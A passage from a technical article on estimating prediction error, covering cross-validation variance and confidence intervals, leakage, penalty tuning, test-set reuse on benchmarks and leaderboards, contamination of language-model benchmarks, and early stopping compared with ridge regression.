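| 100 (leave-one-out) | 99 | 1.11 | 2.04 |
| True error of the final fit | 100 | 1.11 | 2.02 |

Five folds work nearly as well as a hundred when there are ten predictors, but they overstate the error by a third when there are fifty. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of folds, $k$, unless a shortcut exists.

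*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that, apart from terms that shrink faster than $1/n$, the variance of the $k$-fold cross-validation estimate is the same for every fixed $k$, as long as each fit depends only on its own training set. An example affects the estimate through its own held-out loss and through the models it helps to fit. Every example is tested once and used in $k-1$ fits, so for any $k$ it has a weight of $1/n$ in both roles. O'Connell and Speiser dispute the common textbook warning that leave-one-out has a high variance because its training sets are almost identical.

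The smaller terms generally favour more folds. Leave-one-out has the lowest variance unless extra training data make the estimate more variable, which O'Connell and Speiser consider unusual. In their simulations with 250 examples, the variance of the squared-error estimate fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out. Measures that compare pairs of cases, such as the AUC, are an exception. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Ordinary $k$-fold cross-validation compares only pairs within the same fold, and five folds gave a less variable AUC than ten.

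Their formulas also imply that folds are better than repeated random splits. Ten random splits into 90% training and 10% test data take as much computation as ten folds, but they leave about 35% of the examples untested and test others more than once. This makes the part of the variance that comes from the tested examples 1.9 times as large.

An analyst can also repeat $k$-fold cross-validation with new random folds and average the results. This removes some of the variation caused by the random split, but the estimate still depends on which data were sampled. The spread between repeats therefore does not measure how far the estimate may be from the true error.

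### The error of this model or of the average model

Cross-validation could estimate either the error of the model fitted to the data at hand or the average error of models fitted by the same procedure to many data sets of the same size. Someone about to use a model cares about that model's error, while a researcher comparing methods may care more about the average. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for linear regression by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error more accurately than the error of the fitted model.

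Adding a linear function of the predictors to the outcomes shifts every least-squares fit by that same function, so the held-out errors don't change. The cross-validation error therefore depends on the outcomes only through the least-squares residuals. The model's actual error depends only on how far its coefficients are from the true ones. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the residuals and the coefficients are independent once the inputs are fixed, so the cross-validation error and the actual error are independent too.

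As a result, a low cross-validation error is not evidence that this data set produced unusually good coefficients. Cross-validating a different data set with the same inputs would be just as informative about the fitted model. Bates and colleagues show that the same is true of Mallows's $C_p$, the bootstrap, and a single train-test split followed by a refit to all the data.

The distinction matters most when the number of predictors is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples. With few predictors and many examples, the two errors are nearly equal. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found that the cross-validation estimate correlated only weakly with the model's actual error, both with and without regularisation.

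### Confidence intervals and nested cross-validation

The usual confidence interval treats the $n$ held-out losses as independent and takes their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$ as the standard error. Bates and colleagues tested this interval on a lasso logistic regression with 90 examples and 1,000 predictors, four of them relevant. It missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

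The losses are not independent. The same model predicts all the examples in a fold, and models for different folds share most of their training data. If any two losses have an average correlation $\rho$, and each has variance $a$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{a}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

In this example the true variance was about 2.65 times the usual estimate, so the intervals would need to be about 1.6 times as wide. With $n=90$, an average correlation of only 0.02 is enough to cause a gap this large.

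*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested 95% intervals based on the spread of scores between folds. Over 1,833 data sets and three algorithms, the intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time on average. Using a $t$ distribution instead of a normal distribution raised this to 70%.

O'Connell and Speiser find that the usual interval is right in large samples when the fitting procedure minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, as in unpenalised logistic regression scored by cross-entropy. The terms the interval leaves out then become negligible. Otherwise they can be large, and for one classifier scored by squared error they made up 45% of the main part of the variance. Even in the favourable case, the sample may have to be large. In least-squares simulations with 20 predictors, Bates and colleagues found that the usual intervals did badly until there were about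 400 examples.

Bates and colleagues repair the interval by measuring directly how far cross-validation tends to be off:

1. Split the data into $k$ folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other $k-1$ folds to get an error estimate.
3. Fit the model to all of those $k-1$ folds and compute its average loss on the fold set aside.
4. Record the squared difference between the two results.
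5. Record also the variance of the losses on the fold set aside, divided by the size of the fold. This is how much step 3 varies by chance because the fold is small.
6. Repeat for every fold and for many random splits. The average from step 4 minus the average from step 5 estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation.

The square root of that estimate, slightly rescaled, replaces the usual standard error. Without the subtraction, noise in the average loss on a small fold would make the interval too wide.

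| Simulation, intervals meant to miss 10% of the time | Ordinary misses | Nested misses | Width of nested interval relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 examples, 20 predictors | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Lasso logistic, 90 examples, 1,000 correlated predictors | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
| Lasso linear, 50 examples, 500 predictors | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Lasso linear, 100 examples, 500 predictors | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |

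With ten folds and the 200 random splits that Bates and colleagues used, nested cross-validation takes 20,000 fits instead of ten. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) is an attempt to reduce this computation. Sun and Tibshirani (2022) extended the method to models of survival times in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*. There too, the ordinary intervals did worst when predictors outnumbered examples, and the nested intervals missed the test error about as often as intended.

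### Leakage

Cross-validation fails when information about the held-out examples reaches the fitting procedure. This problem, called leakage, can make a model with no predictive value look very accurate.

The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives an example with 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 random predictors unrelated to the class, so no classifier can do better than 50% error on new cases. An analyst uses all 50 cases to pick the 100 predictors most correlated with the class, then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier on those 100. Over 50 simulations, the cross-validation error averaged 3%.

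With 50 cases, a useless predictor's correlation with the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The best 100 out of 5,000 therefore all have correlations beyond about 0.33 in absolute value. The selection used the held-out cases, so these correlations also appear in the held-out folds, but they won't appear in new cases. The remedy is to repeat the selection, and every other step that uses the outcome, inside step 3 of cross-validation, using only the $k-1$ training folds.

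Choosing $\lambda$ also uses the outcome, so the cross-validation error of the chosen $\lambda$ is too low on average. The same bias affects any model chosen for its validation score. Suppose an analyst tests 20 unrelated classifiers, each with a true error of 50%, on 50 cases each. The measured error rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and the lowest averages about 37%. The bias is smaller when choosing among penalties, because neighbouring values of $\lambda$ give similar predictions.

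Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used simulated data with no difference between the classes to measure how much cross-validation underestimates error when it is also used to tune the classifier. They tuned two kinds of classifier and recorded the cross-validation error of the best setting. This error was below 30% in 18.5% of data sets for shrunken centroids, which assign a case to the class with the nearest average, and in 38% of data sets for support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin. On independent data, both did no better than chance.

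Varma and Simon's remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but it has a different purpose from the interval method above. An outer loop sets aside one fold at a time. An inner cross-validation on the remaining folds chooses $\lambda$, and the resulting model is tested on the fold set aside. The error estimates were very close to the error on independent data. Because the chosen $\lambda$ may differ between outer folds, the method estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the choice of $\lambda$. The same bias builds up when many analysts tune their models on one shared test set.

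Random splitting causes leakage when the examples depend on each other. Suppose a hospital has ten records for each of 100 patients. Each outcome is the sum of a stable personal level with variance 1, which the inputs do not explain, and independent noise with variance 1. A flexible model can identify a patient from the inputs and predict the average of that patient's other records. If each fold contains one record per patient, the cross-validation error is $1+1/9\approx1.11$. For a new patient, the model can only predict the overall average, so the error is about 2. Keeping all of a patient's records in the same fold makes cross-validation estimate the error for new patients.

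The same thing happens with data ordered in time. If a price changes each day by an independent random amount with variance 1, the average of yesterday's and tomorrow's prices predicts today's with a mean squared error of 0.5. Cross-validation with random folds measures the error of this kind of filling in. A forecast for the next day has an error of at least 1, and a forecast 30 days ahead has an error of at least 30. To measure forecasting error, an analyst has to train on earlier data and test on later data.

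Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed reports of such mistakes, known as leakage, and found them in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers in total. They also re-examined studies of civil war in which complex models had seemed to predict far better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage. The survey doesn't provide an error rate, because it includes only papers in which someone had looked for leakage and found it.

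### How uncertain the chosen penalty is

Even without leakage, the chosen $\lambda$ is an estimate from limited data. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, simulated medical risk models in 60 scenarios, with 1,000 data sets in each. They used ten-fold cross-validation to choose the ridge and lasso penalties from 251 candidate values.

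They judged the models by the calibration slope, which comes from regressing new outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, as in an overfitted model, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

The next table gives the typical distance of the slope from 1 on a logarithmic scale, where slopes of 0.5 and 2 are both 0.69 from 1. The scenarios have five uncorrelated, relevant predictors and an outcome that occurs in half the patients. Firth's correction is a mild penalty that needs no tuning.

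| Patients | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso | Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.25 | 2.23 | 4.05 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 2.91 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With 30 or 50 patients, ridge and the lasso did worse than no penalty, and with 100 or more they did slightly better. The lasso results for the smallest samples depend partly on Van Calster and colleagues' choice to assign a slope of 10 whenever the lasso selected no predictors. Both methods did better when the predictors were correlated.

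Across data sets from the same scenario, the amount of shrinkage a method applied was usually negatively correlated with the amount needed. The one-coefficient ridge example helps explain this. Suppose the true coefficient is 1, the noise has variance 1, and an analyst estimates the best penalty as $\lambda=1/b^2$, where $b$ is the least-squares estimate. If $b$ is 2, the ideal multiplier is 0.5, but the estimated penalty gives 0.8. If $b$ is 1, no shrinkage is needed, but the estimated penalty gives a multiplier of 0.5. Cross-validation has a similar weakness. When a sample exaggerates an effect, the held-out folds tend to contain the same exaggeration, so the exaggerated effect seems to predict them well and the chosen penalty is small.

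Riley and colleagues chose penalties by five-fold cross-validation and found calibration slopes from about 0 to 5 in their smallest simulated samples. Using ten folds made almost no difference. For ridge, the chosen $\lambda$ varied less when they ran cross-validation on 200 bootstrap samples, drawn from the data with replacement, and took the median $\lambda$.

Better tuning has limited benefit because the best penalty differs between data sets. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) reports that in small samples $\lambda$ varied substantially even when chosen by a hypothetical analyst who knew every patient's true risk. The best penalty also depends on what the analyst wants from the model. *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage* notes that the $\lambda$ with the lowest cross-validated prediction error may be far from the best one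 for calibration.

Cross-validation also tends to choose too large a penalty in small samples, because each fit uses fewer examples than the final model. Part of this effect depends on whether the software adds the penalty to a summed or an averaged loss. With a summed loss, the ridge rule $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$ does not depend on $n$. With an averaged loss, the best $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/n$, so the best value for 90% of the data is 11% too large for all of it.

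*Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* proposes a correction in which the analyst draws examples with replacement to build a data set slightly larger than the original, so that with ten folds each training part has the original size $n$. Cross-validation on 100 such data sets gives an average error for each $\lambda$. In a simulation with 900 patients, the recommended sample size for that setting, about 65% of the ridge and lasso models tuned this way had a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, compared with 46% of unpenalised models. With 680 patients, the shares were 53% and 35%.

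Sampling with replacement also causes some leakage, because about 63% of the examples in each held-out part have a copy in the training part. This leakage favours smaller penalties. In these simulations that moved $\lambda$ in the right direction, but in other settings it may not offset the excess shrinkage by the right amount. For samples that are too small, Van Calster and colleagues recommend collecting more data, reducing the number of predictors beforehand, or not building a model.

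## Repeated use of the same held-out data

Choosing among $k$ models by their held-out scores amounts to fitting one more parameter, with $k$ possible values, to the held-out data. Nested cross-validation corrects the resulting bias in the chosen model's score when one analyst follows a fixed procedure, but it can't when thousands of researchers score their models on the same public test set for a decade.

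### Candidates fixed in advance

Suppose someone fixes a classifier before looking at $n$ held-out examples. Let $A$ be its accuracy on new data and $\hat A$ its accuracy on the held-out examples. $\hat A$ is the mean of $n$ independent values, each 0 or 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a mean strays from its expected value:

$$P\big(|\hat A-A|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

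With $k$ classifiers, the chance that at least one strays this far is at most the sum of the $k$ separate chances, $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is called the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the scores of all $k$ classifiers on $n$ held-out examples are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values. For large $k$, the margin $\varepsilon$ grows only as about $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=5\%$, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one classifier, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. With 100 examples, each margin is ten times as wide.

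The same margin limits how much a wrong choice can reduce accuracy. At worst, the winner's score is $\varepsilon$ too high and the best candidate's score is $\varepsilon$ too low, so the winner is at most $2\varepsilon$ less accurate than the best.

If 1,000 classifiers guess by flipping a coin on 10,000 held-out examples with two classes, each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its held-out score has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 1,000 scores is about 51.6%. For $k$ such classifiers and $n$ examples, the average lead of the highest score over 50% is at most $\sqrt{\ln k/(2n)}$, or 1.9 points here.

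### Choices that depend on earlier scores

Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier that does not depend on the held-out examples. An analyst who uses held-out scores to design the next classifier breaks this condition, and can do much worse than the coin-flip example suggests.

Suppose the analyst scores the 1,000 coin-flippers, reverses every one that got less than 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. Each classifier is then right on about 50.4% of the held-out examples. A typical held-out example therefore gets about 504 correct votes out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 16, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. On new examples it is still right 50% of the time.

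The analyst used the thousand scores to decide which classifiers to reverse, so the final vote is one of $2^{1000}$ that might have been built. With $k=2^{1000}$, the ceiling given by the formula for the average lead rises from 1.9 points to 18.6. More generally, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that using $k$ scores in this way can bias the result by as much as $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas candidates fixed in advance give an error of order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$.

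Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst whose method looks harmless. The data had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 predictors, none of them related to the yes-or-no outcome. The analyst kept a predictor only if its correlation with the outcome had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. About 500 predictors pass that check by chance. A simple vote of 500 selected predictors was right on more than 63% of the held-out examples, but on only 50% of new ones.

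Repeating every step inside cross-validation would remove this bias, but only if someone can write the steps down and rerun them. A researcher's successive hunches rarely allow that. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed to restrict what the analyst learns about the held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The analyst sees the whole training set, but only the algorithm can read the held-out set.
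2. The analyst asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a classifier. The algorithm computes it on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, it returns the training average.
4. Otherwise it returns the held-out average plus random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

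As long as the training average is about right, the analyst learns only that it is about right. The noise also limits how much any single held-out example can influence the answers. With a threshold of 4 points, the analyst's classifier no longer overfitted the held-out set in the experiment on useless predictors. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the predictors a weak real effect, the analyst still found a good classifier.

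In theory, the number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with $n$, provided that few of them concern overfitted classifiers. But the constants are large, and the theorem requires about 70 million held-out examples to answer 1,000 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence when fewer than ten classifiers are overfitted. Dwork and colleagues used much weaker settings in their experiments than the proof requires.

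### Evidence from competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits each test set at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part determine the final ranking. The difference between the two scores therefore shows how far contestants have overfitted the public part. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

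The study found little substantial overfitting. The largest of the competitions judged by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples, and its public and private scores were almost the same. If all the submissions had been fixed in advance, luck could have inflated the best public score by no more than 0.5 percentage points on average. The majority-vote trick, applied to the same number of random guessers, would have raised the public score by about 12 points, so the contestants had plenty of room to overfit.

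Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In two of the four largest accuracy competitions, the public and private scores differed by about a point, but in one of those two the private scores were higher. Statistical tests often showed larger gaps than chance alone would produce, so mild overfitting probably occurred.

Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had public scores noticeably higher than private scores. One had a split that was not properly random. The other four had very small test sets, including one with measurements from only seven people and one with 90 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

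### Rebuilding two image benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes) for nearly ten years. That year, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

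With $L_S$ for the error on the old test set and $L_{S'}$ for the error on the new one, the difference has three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{test-set reuse}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{different images}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}} .$$

Here $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors on unlimited images from the old and new sources. Sampling error is only about one percentage point for 10,000 images, so it cannot explain the drop.

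Later models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, even though they came out of more years of tuning on the same images. If reuse of the old test sets had caused the losses, these models should have lost the most. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet, and the order of the models hardly changed.

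Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they asked at least ten paid workers about each candidate image and recorded how many said it showed the intended object. They matched the main new test set to the old one on this measure as closely as they could, and average accuracy fell by 12 points. On a test set built only from the images that workers picked most often, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the old set. Changing the selection rules thus moved accuracy by 14 points, even though all the images were correctly labelled.

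The experiment does not rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount. In that case the models' ranking would have stayed the same, and the drop in scores would look like the effect of a change of images.

### Why reuse does so little damage

One proposed explanation is that researchers mostly notice whether a new model beats the best one so far and ignore other scores. Blum and Hardt built this habit into a leaderboard algorithm called the Ladder, which reveals much less about the test set than a full list of scores would. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers unintentionally follow a similar procedure.

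Reusing held-out data also does less harm when the candidate models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. The test scores of similar models tend to be too high or too low together, so a thousand near-copies count for far fewer than a thousand candidates in the union bound. Even without allowing for similarity, the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set are enough to score about 257,000 models of typical accuracy to within one percentage point of their true accuracy, with 95% confidence, if nobody uses the scores to design the models. Allowing for similarity makes the number of models about four times as large.

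Having more classes can also limit overfitting from test set reuse. The majority-vote trick works on two classes because reversing a classifier that is usually wrong makes it usually right. With a thousand classes, knowing that an answer is wrong gives little information about which one is right. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) studied this effect in theory and in experiments in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. It can't fully explain the limited overfitting seen in practice, since many Kaggle competitions have only two classes.

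In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much tuning on the test set inflates reported accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. For each of eight network designs per benchmark, they tried 30 random settings, such as learning rates, and chose the best once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a language task with a much smaller test set.

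When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all the designs on the test set, only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places across the five benchmarks, and the best design stayed the same. When they tuned just one design on the test set and the others on validation data, it overtook at least one of them in 18 of 40 cases. They chose the settings at random, however, so the experiment does not cover researchers who use each result to decide what to try next.

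### Choosing the best of many language models

The 18 cases resemble what happened on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous language models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

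Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model in the ranking to see how much chance affected the scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If 27 equally good versions had scores this uncertain, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

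Some of the gain from private testing is real, because a company that tests different versions can pick a better one. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and part of that difference may reflect quality. Companies can also train on the questions that Arena users ask. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. It gained little on other tasks.

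### Test questions in the training data

A different problem, called contamination, arises when the test questions are in the training data. The bound from counting candidates then fails even for $k=1$, because the model depends directly on the test examples. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual causes. The web text that developers collect for training includes benchmark files, as well as blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Some fine-tuning data sets contain benchmark questions, and some developers add them on purpose.

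*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (language models before any fine-tuning) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test set word for word, with the reference answers, and one reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The next table gives the share of problems each model reproduced from HumanEval, a programming test, and its average score on all the benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong.

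| Base model | HumanEval reproduced | Average score | Reproduced items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is harsh because ERNIE might have solved some of those problems anyway, but it also misses leaked questions that a model has only partly memorised.

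Rankings on language-model benchmarks are more fragile than those on ImageNet, where the models in Recht and colleagues' study had mostly been trained on the same images. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites evidence that rankings stay stable only when the models share their training data, whereas each language-model developer assembles its own.

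*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaked test data by adding between 1 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems to the training text of small language models. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores. At about a hundred copies, roughly 2% of the largest model's training text, the scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

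Rewording test questions does not always reveal that a model was trained on them. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers, where the right answer depended on an arbitrary code that no model could work out. Fine-tuning on the codes raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points above chance, and the gain was nearly the same when the tasks were paraphrased. The models had to remember only one short fact per task, and a change of wording disrupts that less than it disrupts recall of a long memorised solution.

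Grading rules can also leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a music task whose instructions specify no vocal ranges. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list the task's instructions, its output included the four ranges that the hidden tests check. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so this is weaker evidence of a leak than a copied spelling mistake. But when the model worked on 63 tasks from the same benchmark, its output included hidden rules for nine of them, compared with one for its predecessor.

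*Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after a round of use. This limits the overfitting that comes from repeatedly selecting models on the same data, but it helps against contamination only if the next test set is not in the training data.

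## Early stopping and weight decay in neural networks

There is no formula for a neural network's weights as there is for ridge regression's coefficients, so training improves the weights in many small steps. This allows two more ways to regularise. Early stopping ends training before the network fits its training data as closely as it can. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In least squares, both are closely related to ridge regression.

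### Gradient descent fits strong directions first

Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this from each new position. The step size $\eta$, also called the learning rate, scales each move.

For least squares we can follow every step exactly. Take the loss $\frac12\|y-X\beta\|^2$ and start with all coefficients at zero. As in ridge regression, a rotation replaces the predictors by uncorrelated combinations, and gradient descent treats each combination separately. For a combination whose squared training values sum to $d^2$, with least-squares coefficient $b$, one step changes the current coefficient $\beta$ to

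$$\beta+\eta d^2(b-\beta).$$

Each step removes a fraction $\eta d^2$ of the remaining distance to $b$. After $t$ steps the coefficient is therefore

$$\big[1-(1-\eta d^2)^t\big]\,b .$$

Ridge regression multiplies $b$ by $d^2/(d^2+\lambda)$. With the penalty $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$, the two multipliers nearly agree for weak directions. After 50 steps they are:

| $\eta d^2$ | Gradient descent, 50 steps | Ridge, $\lambda=1/(50\eta)$ |
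|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.833 |
| 0.01 | 0.395 | 0.333 |
| 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.048 |

Stopping at step 50 leaves the coefficient almost unfitted in the weakest direction, where least-squares estimates are noisiest. In the strongest direction, gradient descent has almost fully fitted the coefficient, while ridge still shrinks it by a sixth.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that the stopped coefficients also minimise the squared error plus a quadratic penalty. The ridge penalty is also quadratic, but the strength of this one differs between directions. It is nearly equal to the ridge penalty in the table's weakest direction and about 39 times weaker in the strongest.

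Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, recover the implicit penalty from early stopping using only the fitted weights. When training stops early, the gradient of the loss is not zero, and their method looks for the penalty whose gradient would exactly cancel it.

### How far early stopping and ridge can differ

Ali and colleagues compare the expected squared errors of the two methods, leaving out the noise in new outcomes. They let the step size go to zero, so that $(1-\eta d^2)^t$ becomes $e^{-x}$ with $x=\eta t d^2$. At the matching penalty, ridge leaves a fraction $1/(1+x)$ of each coefficient unfitted. Two inequalities hold for every $x\ge0$:

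$$e^{-x}\le\frac{1}{1+x},\qquad 1-e^{-x}\le1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

The left inequality implies that early stopping never has more bias than ridge, and the right one implies that its variance is at most $1.2985^2\approx1.69$ times as large. Its total error is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time. The ratio of the two fitted fractions is largest near $x=1.8$, where gradient descent has fitted 83% of a coefficient and ridge 64%.

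If the linear model is correct, this bound holds for any predictors and any true coefficients, whether the error is measured on the coefficients or on the predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove it only on average over true coefficient vectors pointing in all directions. With the same averaging and the best setting for each method, the error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 predictors, the ratio was 1.004.

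The case with 100 examples and 90 predictors behaves similarly. With a step size of 0.0001, the large-sample approximation gives an error on new data of 2 before the first step and about 1.60 after 75 steps, compared with 1.59 for the best ridge penalty. By step 500 the error has risen to about 2.1, worse than ignoring the predictors. With enough steps it reaches the least-squares error of about 11, while the training error falls throughout.

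Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, show that gradient descent with a suitable stopping time has an error at most a constant factor larger than ridge regression's, for any true coefficients. On some problems, even with the best penalty, ridge's error shrinks much more slowly than that of gradient descent as data accumulate. Ridge uses the same penalty in every direction, so a penalty strong enough to suppress noise in directions where the inputs vary little also shrinks large effects in directions where they vary a lot. The proof assumes a correct linear model and inputs that, after rescaling, have independent components without heavy tails.

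*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that the best explicit penalty can be nearly efficient where the best early stopping cannot. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result of Wu and colleagues, who ignore constant factors, because the methods differ by a constant factor when the signal is spread evenly over many directions.

Early stopping matters more in classification. If a logistic regression has enough parameters to separate the training classes, larger coefficients always lower the training loss, so gradient descent increases them without limit. The predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, and a single wrong prediction on a new case then has a very large cross-entropy loss. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025), Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the excess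 loss on new data grows to infinity if training continues indefinitely, but approaches zero as the training set grows if training stops at the right time.

### Stopping by a validation set

The best stopping time depends on the unknown true coefficients, so in practice people choose it with held-out data. A single training run passes through every stopping time, whereas ridge needs a separate solution for each penalty. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, describes the basic procedure:

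1. Split the data into a training set and a validation set, for example two to one.
2. Train on the training set only, and measure the validation error every few epochs.
3. Stop when the validation error is higher than at the previous check.
4. Keep the weights from that previous check.

Real validation curves are too jagged for step 3. In one of Prechelt's runs, on a glass classification data set, the validation error had 16 local minima before it began to rise for good around epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Stopping shortly after an early dip at epoch 45 would have cut training time to about a seventh and raised the validation error by only 1.1%.

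More patient rules wait for stronger evidence and then return the weights with the lowest validation error so far. Prechelt compared 14 such rules on 1,296 training runs, covering 12 problems and networks with up to 32 hidden units. One kind of rule stops when the validation error is a given percentage above its lowest value. Another stops after a given number of consecutive rises, checking every five epochs. The table compares some of them with the 2% rule:

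| Stopping rule | Training time | Test error | Runs in which no other rule found a lower validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rises in a row | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| 2% above the lowest | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| 5% above the lowest | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| Eight rises in a row | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Training took about four times as long with the slowest of these stopping rules as with the fastest, and test error was about 4% lower. Prechelt advises using a fast rule unless such a small gain is worth the extra training time.

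Another drawback of early stopping is that the network doesn't learn from the validation examples. In a real application, Prechelt would use the first run to find a reasonable stopping time and then train again from scratch on all the data. The best stopping time may be somewhat different for the larger data set, and the second run has no validation set for finding it.

Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995) showed that with large samples, early stopping helps little even if one knows the optimal time to stop. Ridge regression similarly helps little when the unpenalised fit has little variance.

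### Weight decay and the squared penalty

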